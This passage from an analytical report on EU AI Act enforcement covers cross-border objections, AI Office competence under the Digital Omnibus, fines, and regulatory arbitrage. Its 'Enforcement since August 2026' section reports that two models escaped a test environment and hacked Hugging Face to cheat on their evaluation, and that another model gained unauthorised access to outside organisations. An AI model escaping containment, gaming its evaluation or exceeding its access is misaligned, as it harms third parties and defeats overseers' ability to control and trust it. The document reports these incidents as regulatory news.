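| Objections | Three months from receiving the second notice | 30 days | 4 January 2029 |
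| Commission's decision | Six months from the second notice | 60 days | 4 April 2029 |

The Commission's deadline runs from the German notice, not from the objection. If Estonia objects on the last possible day, the Commission has about three months left, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. Neither article suspends the German ban in the meantime.

Estonia therefore has no more influence over the outcome than Portugal or Greece. It can object, but it cannot decide the dispute or stop the German agency from acting. This is the clearest difference from the GDPR, where a slow lead authority can delay a case for everyone.

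### Gaps in the procedure

The AI Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. In the large Irish GDPR cases, most of the time passed at the equivalent stage, before other authorities saw a draft decision. Delay should do less harm under the AI Act, because an authority in Vienna or Paris can evaluate the tool itself if it thinks the German authority is taking too long.

The procedure also covers only measures against a system. If the Estonian authority had examined the tool first and found nothing wrong with it, the German agency could still ban it in Germany but could not formally object to Estonia's conclusion. Under the GDPR, by contrast, other authorities can object to a draft decision that clears a company.

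If the firm obeys the German order, there is no provisional ban and the Commission has nothing to decide. But two authorities could order different corrections. The German agency might tell the firm to hide applicants' names from the tool, while the Austrian authority tells it to keep the names and retrain the tool on better data. The firm would then have to find a solution that satisfied both, or disobey one and hope that the resulting ban reached the Commission.

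An EU-wide restriction also depends on every state having an authority that can carry it out. Estonia was one of six states that had designated no AI authority by June 2026. A state that still had none in 2029 could not object to the German ban. It would have to restrict the tool but might have nobody with the power to do so.

### Fines remain national

The Commission's decision settles whether the tool can stay on the market, but each state decides under its own law whether the firm should pay a fine, and how much.

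More than one state may fine the firm, since Article 99, reproduced in *Chapter XII*, lists as a factor whether other market surveillance authorities have already fined the same company "for the same infringement". The Act has no rule on which state should act first.

If a Tallinn firm has 60 employees and a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine for breaching its duties on high-risk AI systems is 3% of turnover, or €600,000. That limit applies to each fine separately. Germany could fine the firm €400,000 and Estonia could fine it €5,000, while Austria could issue a warning instead.

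The rule against punishing anyone twice for the same thing restricts combining penalties from different countries. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered two fines on Volkswagen over its manipulation of diesel emissions, €5 million in Italy and €1 billion in Germany (case C-27/22). It held that the rule can apply across borders and to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal. Once one penalty is final, a second for the same facts is lawful only under strict conditions, including coordination between the authorities.

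It is less clear when two AI Act cases would concern the same facts. If Germany punished the firm for harm to applicants in Germany, and Austria for harm to applicants in Austria, a court might well treat the cases as separate. Two fines for the same defective training data would be harder to defend.

The Act is more consistent about the ban than about the fine, and the ban is probably the more serious consequence for a small firm. Losing all its EU customers would cost the Tallinn firm far more than €600,000 if most of its sales are in Europe.

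The logistics company has its own duties as a deployer, such as human oversight. Only the German authorities would normally deal with its conduct, because it used the tool in Germany.

### When the provider says its tool is not high-risk

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only detects duplicate applications. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, such as tools that rank applicants.

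The European Commission's *Article 80* page sets out what happens if an authority disagrees with a provider that its system is not high-risk. The authority evaluates the classification and, if it finds that the system is high-risk, orders the provider to comply. The authority chooses the deadline, and the 15-working-day limit does not apply. That is sensible because a provider that thought it was exempt may have to write all its technical documentation from scratch.

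If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines and the authority must restrict the system. Other states and the Commission can then object, as in the first example. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine even if it corrects the system on time.

Under this wording, a provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it promptly seems to escape a fine. Authorities could easily differ on what counts as an honest mistake. One might accept a two-page explanation of why a tool is harmless, while another might treat it as evidence that the provider never took the question seriously. The Commission would not settle that disagreement, because it concerns the fine.

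### A chatbot built by the maker of its model

Suppose a company in Paris trains its own language model and builds a companion chatbot on it. In 2027, families in Poland discover that the chatbot has been pressing their relatives with dementia to buy expensive upgrades, and that some have lost their savings. This may breach the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

Neither the French nor the Polish market surveillance authority can take the case against the company. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made the AI Office exclusively competent for two groups of systems:

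- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model

The size threshold for the second group is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission already supervises these platforms directly under the Digital Services Act, and legislators wanted it to apply both laws consistently.

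The first group has exceptions, and national authorities keep these systems:

- AI related to the products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices
- AI for critical infrastructure
- AI for the administration of justice
- AI provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"

The last exception is badly drafted. Article 74(6) is about financial supervision, so hardly any system provided by a police force could fall under it. The legislators probably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions, but a company could cite the literal text to contest a national authority's competence.

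The exception also covers systems that the police provide, but not systems they buy. If a model developer sold police an analysis tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the police.

The same division applies to other customers. The AI Office can supervise the company that provides the system, but it can supervise a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. A care home in Warsaw that gives the French chatbot to its residents therefore remains under Polish supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions supply or use.

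Which authority supervises a provider can depend on who owns it. If the company that makes the language model behind the Estonian hiring tool bought the Tallinn firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the tool's provider from national authorities, even if the software stayed the same.

### What national authorities can still do

The Polish authority can ask the AI Office to investigate. It must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach and must send the request through Poland's single point of contact. The request has to name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken.

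The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, explain why. If it goes ahead, it must keep the Polish contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

The four-month limit covers only this reply, and the AI Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation. If the AI Office refuses to act, the Polish authority does not regain the power to act. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the amended AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's urgency procedure.

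A state with no authority or contact point cannot fully use this route. Its residents can still complain directly to the AI Office, which can also investigate on its own initiative.

National authorities have a larger role in inspections. Before inspecting the Paris company, the AI Office must inform the French authority. It can also ask the French authority to carry out the inspection on its behalf, under French law. AI Office officials can enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, the French authorities must help the officials, using the police if necessary.

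If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the AI Office must apply for permission. The judge can check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects the company. But the judge may not demand the case file or review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

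These powers of entry apply only to premises in the EU. If a developer keeps its engineers and servers in California, the AI Office has to rely on remote inspections and on orders to provide access and explanations.

If the AI Office plans to ban or restrict the chatbot in Poland, it must tell the Polish authority beforehand and consult other authorities "where appropriate". None of these authorities can veto the decision, and the objection procedure in the first example does not apply.

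### Commitments and fines

The AI Office can close an investigation without a fine if the company offers commitments, such as blocking purchases by people who show signs of confusion, and the Office makes them binding. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

Otherwise, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and then adopts a decision, which it must publish. If the Paris company has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7% of that, or €140 million.

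The AI Office can fine this company up to €60 million, the limit under Article 99(4), for a breach of any other applicable provision. Those provisions include the duty to support AI literacy, for which Germany and Ireland have no fine. Germany's extra tier of fines for certain other breaches is capped at €50,000.

The difference depends on who built the underlying model, so it is hard to justify by the seriousness of the conduct. Two companies could sell similar chatbots and neglect the same duty, yet only one would risk a fine, of €60 million. In practice the gap will be smaller, because fines must be proportionate and a large one for poor staff training would be hard to defend in court.

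The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines. A company that appeals therefore risks a higher fine, which the Irish High Court could not impose.

### Comparison with the one-stop-shop

| | GDPR one-stop-shop | AI Act, national authorities | AI Act, AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The authority where the company has its main EU establishment | Nobody; each authority can act on its own market | The AI Office |
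| Who can object | Other authorities concerned | Any other market surveillance authority, or the Commission | No authority; states can only make requests and be consulted |
| Who decides | The lead authority, or the European Data Protection Board in a dispute | The national authority, or the Commission in a dispute over a restriction | The AI Office, subject to review by the Court of Justice |
| Deadline for investigating | None until April 2027; then 15 months for ordinary cases, with up to 12 more | None | None, but four months to answer a national request |
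| Deadline for objections | Four weeks | Three months, or 30 days for prohibited practices | Does not apply |
| Deadline for settling a dispute | Normally one month, or two in complex cases | Six months, or 60 days for prohibited practices, from the notice of the ban | Does not apply |
| Who fines | The lead authority, which the Board can tell to raise the fine | Each state separately | The AI Office |
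| If another authority cannot wait | Urgent measures for up to three months | It acts on its own market | It asks the AI Office to act |

The national route does not produce a single decision, but it lets each authority act independently of the company's home authority. The AI Office route is closer to the GDPR's one-stop-shop, because one body leads every case. However, that body is the same wherever the company is based, and other authorities have less power to correct it. The European Data Protection Board forced Ireland to raise several fines on Meta's services, whereas no comparable body can force the AI Office to raise a fine.

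### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's work so far has concerned its other exclusive responsibility, the rules for general-purpose models, which it gained powers to enforce on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most powerful ones, how they meet the special duties for such models.

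Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made these questions more urgent. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

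On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies.

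Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers Constantin cites think the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU. If they were, the developers would find it difficult to avoid their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

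Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Euronews had already described the Commission as investigating in October, but that seems to have meant gathering information.

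By that date, the AI Office had apparently not fined anyone or opened a public case against an AI system under Article 75. It began asking questions quickly, but that is the easiest part of enforcement. Ireland also opened its inquiry into WhatsApp within seven months of the GDPR taking effect, but then took two years to produce a draft decision.

### Should one body supervise these systems?

The best argument for centralising enforcement is that a large developer usually offers much the same chatbot in all 27 member states, so a single investigation and decision can cover all of them. The AI Office also has to understand the underlying model, so it makes sense for the same body to examine the product built on that model.

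Centralising also avoids disputes over competence like the one that undid Italy's fine on OpenAI after the company came under an Irish lead authority. Under Article 75, the AI Office would remain in charge even if OpenAI moved its EU headquarters from Dublin to Rome during an investigation.

However, much depends on the AI Office having enough staff. Stan reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The unit is only part of the Office, and the figure predates most of the new work. The Office must now also supervise chatbots, image generators and the AI features of the largest platforms. It is responsible for pre-market assessments of some high-risk systems, although notified bodies will carry them out, and it may open an EU-level sandbox. For comparison, the Irish Data Protection Commission, which has a different job, had 295 staff in 2025 and a growing backlog.

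The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The Office can borrow national investigators, hire outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Its fines go into the EU's general budget, so they do not directly fund further enforcement.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

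If the AI Office is slow, decisions are delayed across the EU, as they have been in GDPR cases handled by Ireland. A national authority that disagrees can send the Office a reasoned request but cannot issue a competing decision. Delay is a greater risk than inconsistency under this arrangement, because a single decision would at least give everyone using the same chatbot the same treatment.

The AI Office is also exposed to politics. Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently, but it does not apply to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. EU commissioners may not take instructions from governments, but the Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI in November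 while it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public evidence that this has influenced either case, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if the Commission delayed a fine for diplomatic reasons.

The member states accepted the arrangement collectively when the Council, which represents their governments, approved the Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026. The exceptions limit what they gave up by leaving national authorities in charge of fields that have long-established national supervisors or most directly involve the state's own functions, including product safety, finance, infrastructure and the courts.

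The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. In the final law, data protection authorities keep their powers under the GDPR, even over systems that the AI Office supervises. If the Paris company's chatbot used details of people's dementia to choose its sales pitch, the French data protection authority could lead a GDPR case while the AI Office investigated the same conversations under the AI Act.

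On balance, centralising makes sense for these systems, because few companies both develop general-purpose models and sell products built on them, and 27 separate investigations of the same chatbot would waste scarce expertise. The AI Office's lack of deadlines is harder to justify. A time limit for investigations, like the one that will apply to GDPR cases from April 2027, would reduce the main risk without returning cases to national authorities.

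## Whether companies could choose a lenient member state

The expectation that companies will look for the most lenient regulator comes mainly from the GDPR. The website EuroProspects, for example, treats it as a fact that companies engage in "forum shopping among national regulators" under that law. For the same thing to happen under the AI Act, four premises would have to be true:

1. Member states differ in how strictly they enforce the Act.
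2. A company can influence which state's authority acts against it.
3. The company gains more from a lenient authority than it spends on getting one.
4. Authorities in other states cannot undo the result.

### Do the premises hold?

States will almost certainly differ in strictness. Marcelin reports that researchers see a risk of uneven enforcement because most of it remains national. But no authority has enforced a high-risk duty yet, so a company would have to guess which state will be lenient several years from now. Leniency can also end quickly. Ireland's data protection authority proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers in 2022, and three years later it fined TikTok €530 million.

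A company has much less choice over which national authority regulates it under the AI Act than under the GDPR. A provider can avoid a strict authority only by not selling in that authority's state. Deployers have even less choice. A hospital in Vienna, for example, cannot put itself under Portuguese supervision.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A provider that sells across the EU does not avoid these costs by moving to a lenient member state, because it still needs the same documentation and tests for its German customers. It saves only the fine that a stricter home authority might have imposed.

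Authorities in other member states can undo much of the effect of choosing a lenient one. They can ban a system that the lenient authority has not acted against, and the ban can extend to the whole EU. They cannot make the lenient authority impose a fine, but they can fine the company themselves under their own laws.

The general argument fails because a company cannot choose a single regulator for the whole EU, and a lenient regulator in one member state cannot protect it in the others. Companies still have some narrower ways to choose a lenient member state.

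### Choosing a notified body

The Act lets some companies choose who assesses them. Under Article 43, in the consolidated text by Osborne Clarke (2026), a provider whose biometric system needs an outside assessment "may choose any of the notified bodies", in any member state. The provider pays for the assessment, so a notified body that wants repeat business has a reason to be accommodating. A certificate for such a system can last four years and is valid throughout the EU.

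Few Annex III providers can choose a lenient outside assessor, because most assess their own systems. Biometric providers can also assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards, and they have no choice of assessor for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers of systems under the AI Office to apply to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it. A large model developer therefore does not appear to have a choice. Most companies that do have one will be makers of regulated products, such as medical devices.

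The dangers of this system became most visible in medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland in Germany, had checked the company's quality system for years without noticing. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held (case C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem.

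The PIP scandal shows weak checks more than it shows shopping for a lenient assessor. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and nothing suggests that it chose the firm for being easy to deceive. A 2012 undercover investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph is more relevant. The reporters invented a metal hip implant with the same kind of design faults as a model already withdrawn for harming patients, and found notified bodies willing to help it onto the market. A manufacturer that wanted a lenient assessor could evidently find one, though the investigation could not show how many real manufacturers did.

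After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU required experts from the Commission and other member states to help assess notified bodies for medical devices, and required the bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers. The number of notified bodies fell from roughly 80 to about 50. This left manufacturers with fewer weak assessors to choose from, but also with long queues. Partly because of the queues, the EU postponed deadlines for older devices in 2023.

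The AI Act adopts only some of these safeguards:

- The Commission and other member states can object to a new notified body within two weeks, or two months if it has no accreditation certificate.
- The Commission can investigate a body's competence and suspend or withdraw its designation if the member state does not act.
- Notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they have refused, so a company cannot quietly take a rejected system to another one.

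The Act does not require experts from other member states to help assess every applicant for notified body status. Bodies that assess medical devices still undergo this check under medical device law, but those that assess only biometric systems do not. A lenient notified body is therefore most likely to keep operating in biometrics.

### Placing the EU entity or representative

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in a member state before it sells a high-risk system in the EU. The representative keeps the main compliance documents available for ten years and answers authorities' questions. It must end the arrangement if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. But neither the representative's address nor the location of a company's EU headquarters determines which national authority may act.

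Location still has some smaller effects:

- **Evidence.** An authority that needs to search an office in another state depends on help from the authority there, and a slow reply could delay the case.
- **Political support.** Any member state can object to another's ban, but the one where the company employs people has the most reason to.
- **Certificates.** If a notified body loses its designation, the authority in the provider's home state can help to keep a properly issued certificate alive for nine months and then extend it for up to a year. It must first confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body must take over.
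- **Data protection.** The main EU establishment still determines the lead authority under the GDPR. For a model developer that trains on personal data, this may matter more than any effect under the AI Act.

Car approvals show why it matters that authorities outside the home state can act. A carmaker could have a model approved in any member state and sell it in all of them. In 2016 Germany concluded that some Fiat Chrysler cars approved in Italy had illegal devices that switched off their emission controls. Italy disagreed, and Germany had to take the dispute to the Commission. Rules in force since 2020 have given other states and the Commission stronger powers to test cars and act against them. The AI Act gives authorities outside the home state this kind of power from the start.

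### Why technology companies went to Ireland

The arrival of large technology companies in Ireland, the most common example of regulatory arbitrage in Europe, is weaker evidence than it looks. Apple opened in Cork in 1980, Google came to Dublin in 2003 and Facebook chose the city in 2008. They cannot have come for the GDPR's one-stop-shop, because the Commission only proposed the regulation in 2012.

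Technology companies that chose Ireland could still have valued a lenient regulator. Under the EU's earlier data protection directive, much of the law that applied to a company also depended on where it was established, and the Irish authority had only about 30 staff as late as 2014. However, Ireland also offered a 12.5% corporate tax rate, an English-speaking workforce, freedom to recruit from across the EU, and a growing number of other technology companies. Economists at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute have estimated that a higher tax rate would have attracted considerably fewer foreign companies. Drug makers and aircraft leasing firms also cluster in Ireland, although the data protection authority hardly matters to them.

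Tax and labour would therefore probably have been enough to attract the technology companies to Ireland. No study appears to have isolated the regulator's effect, so the regulator could have been decisive for some of them. That is more plausible for TikTok and OpenAI, which set up their Irish headquarters when the one-stop-shop already existed.

Companies respond to data protection law when they can do so easily. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Facebook confirmed that it would move its agreements with about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one. It could do this by changing the contracts, without moving an office. But the change took those users outside the GDPR, whereas switching to another member state would only have given Facebook a different regulator under the same law.

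Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the motives:

- **What companies do when the regulator becomes stricter.** Ireland has imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines, and the largest companies have stayed. This suggests that leniency was not their main reason for being there, though leaving would also be expensive.
- **What happens when the tax advantage shrinks.** Since 2024 the largest groups have faced a minimum rate of 15% in Ireland. If new companies keep coming at the same pace, tax explains less than people assumed.
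- **Where companies put decisions about data.** If a company kept its staff and profits in one state but moved responsibility for personal data to another, tax and labour could not explain the choice.
- **Internal documents.** A memo that compared regulators would be the best evidence, and a court or parliamentary inquiry might be able to obtain one.

### Calling a system not high-risk

A provider can avoid most high-risk duties, until an authority checks, by declaring that its Annex III system poses no significant risk. Making this declaration is much cheaper than moving to another country.

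Yew and colleagues call this kind of conduct "avoision", which means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A company might add a human who mostly repeats the software's advice, present commercial work as scientific research, or market an education system as a general-purpose model. In 2025 they found few documented cases under the AI Act, so they relied on comparisons with examples from other fields, such as Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

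These strategies depend on the Act's wording, which is the same in every member state. A passive authority only makes a challenge less likely, and a provider that sells in ten countries needs the authorities in all ten to be passive.

The Digital Omnibus makes wrong declarations slightly harder to find. The provider must still register the system in the EU database, but the European Parliament and Council no longer require the entry to include a summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the member states where the system is available. An Austrian inspector can still ask for the full reasoning, but she can no longer use the database to see which of these systems are available in Austria.

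Experience with ordinary products suggests that many breaches will go unnoticed. In 2017 the Commission reported that 32% of inspected toys and 58% of inspected electronics failed EU requirements on safety or consumer information. Inspectors tend to pick suspicious products, so the rates for the whole market are probably lower. The Commission also found that national authorities differed widely in resources and activity, but the authorities' records were too inconsistent to rank them reliably by strictness.

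That evidence does not show manufacturers moving to states with few inspections. The clearest warning about companies seeking out lenient states comes from customs, where the European Court of Auditors found in 2021 that uneven checks could let dishonest importers choose entry points with weaker controls. Customs is a poor parallel for AI, because most software has no port of entry and a provider can offer it in every member state at once.

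### Launching first where nobody supervises

A state without penalty rules probably cannot fine anyone under the Act, so a provider could launch there first and avoid fines for a time. But a tool sold only in Croatia earns much less than one sold across the EU, and authorities elsewhere can act as soon as the tool reaches their markets.

The exemption for older systems gives firms a better reason to launch early. A single sale in any member state before the deadline exempts later units of a high-risk system, provided the system is unchanged. A firm could sell its hiring tool to one customer in Zagreb in November 2027 and then offer the unchanged product in all 27 member states under the exemption.

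Croatia has no legal advantage over Germany here, because the high-risk duties do not apply in any member state before the deadline. In practice, a dishonest provider might find it easier to backdate a sale in Croatia if nobody is checking. Once the tool reached another state's market, an authority there could challenge the date. It could also decide that a later update was a significant change, so the exemption may not last long for software that changes every few weeks.

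A provider also cannot use an emergency permit from a lenient authority to enter the whole EU market. Article 46 lets an authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or protecting life. The permit is temporary and covers only the authority's own state, and the Commission and other states have 15 days to object.

A company could also look for an easy sandbox, but a favourable report from one state does not bind authorities in another.

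### Moving in or out of the AI Office's reach

A model developer might prefer to have national authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise its chatbot. Moving the chatbot to a subsidiary would not achieve this, because the AI Office's competence extends to companies in the same group. The developer would have to let an independent company build and sell the chatbot, giving up control of the product and much of the profit. Most developers would not find this worthwhile, because the AI Office would still supervise the model, and national authorities in every state where the chatbot was on sale could act against the product.

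The exceptions to the AI Office's competence are easier to use. If the developer put its chatbot in a toy, national authorities would supervise that version. But the toy would also have to meet toy safety rules, and the AI Office would still supervise the developer's ordinary chatbot.

A smaller company might want the opposite, since one EU supervisor is simpler than 27 national ones. It would have to develop its own general-purpose model, join a group that has one, or perhaps heavily modify somebody else's. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few small companies could afford that for a leading model. The change could also leave a company worse off, because the AI Office can fine companies for breaches that some national laws leave unpunished.

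### When the strictest authority decides

Companies that sell in every member state may more often face the opposite problem. If one national authority bans an AI system and nobody objects in time, the ban extends to every member state, so a strict authority has more power when the others are passive.

Changing a product everywhere is often cheaper than maintaining several versions, so a company may follow the most demanding authority without waiting for a ban. This protects people if that authority is right. The Commission can overturn a mistaken ban, but a small firm may have lost its customers by then.

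The number of authorities makes conflicting demands more likely. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* warns that these authorities and 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights could each interpret the Act differently. The 2,000 presumably include regional and local product inspectors, many of whom will rarely see an AI system. Cabas Arráiz mapped only 72 bodies across 30 countries. The larger number exaggerates the risk, although 72 bodies are enough to give companies incompatible answers.

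Large developers can also keep a product out of the EU altogether. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new AI model that could process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators. Developers use the threat of arbitrage to argue for lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is sceptical of such arguments, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. That warning concerns competition between countries around the world, not between member states. A company that moved development abroad would still be subject to the AI Act if it kept selling in the EU.

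### The case for some variation

Lewis and colleagues argue that the AI Act should at first serve as a framework for learning which measures work, because the technology changes quickly and methods of assessing its risks are immature. On this view, differences between states could be useful. If Ireland's employment regulator and Germany's Network Agency examined hiring tools in different ways, for example, others could adopt whichever method found more problems.

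Variation can also limit the damage from a mistake. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, studied American courts' use of software that predicts reoffending. States choose their own tools, so a single failure cannot compromise courts across the whole country.

Rost also reports that no American body monitors the tools across states, that there is no standard way to report incidents, and that states do not share performance data. They can therefore make different mistakes without learning from each other. The EU could have the same problem. Lewis and colleagues point out that the authorities for each type of regulated product already have an EU-wide group, but found it unclear whether the fields in Annex III would get their own. The AI Board's sub-group for market surveillance authorities could fill part of this gap if its members share their test methods and results.

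Variation in enforcement can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as a job applicant whom a biased tool rejects in a state with no inspections. Authorities should therefore be free to try different test methods and priorities if they publish what they find. This reasoning does not justify tolerating states that do not enforce the Act at all, because authorities learn little without inspections.

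### How plausible each route is

| Route | Large model developers | Smaller providers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lenient notified body | Very unlikely for systems under the AI Office, because the Commission assigns the assessment | Plausible for biometric systems; less so for medical devices, where controls are tighter |
| Placing the EU entity or representative | Unlikely to help under the AI Act, but it still determines the GDPR lead authority | Unlikely, because moving would usually cost more than it saved |
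| Calling a system not high-risk | Possible, but one supervisor and close public attention make discovery more likely | The most plausible route, especially for a firm that sells in only a few states; it does not have to move |
| Launching first where nobody supervises | Unlikely, because a large product attracts attention across the EU | Plausible as a way to get the exemption for older systems, but almost any state would do |
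| Restructuring around the AI Office | Unlikely, because avoiding it means giving up control of the product | Very unlikely, because joining it requires a general-purpose model or a new owner |
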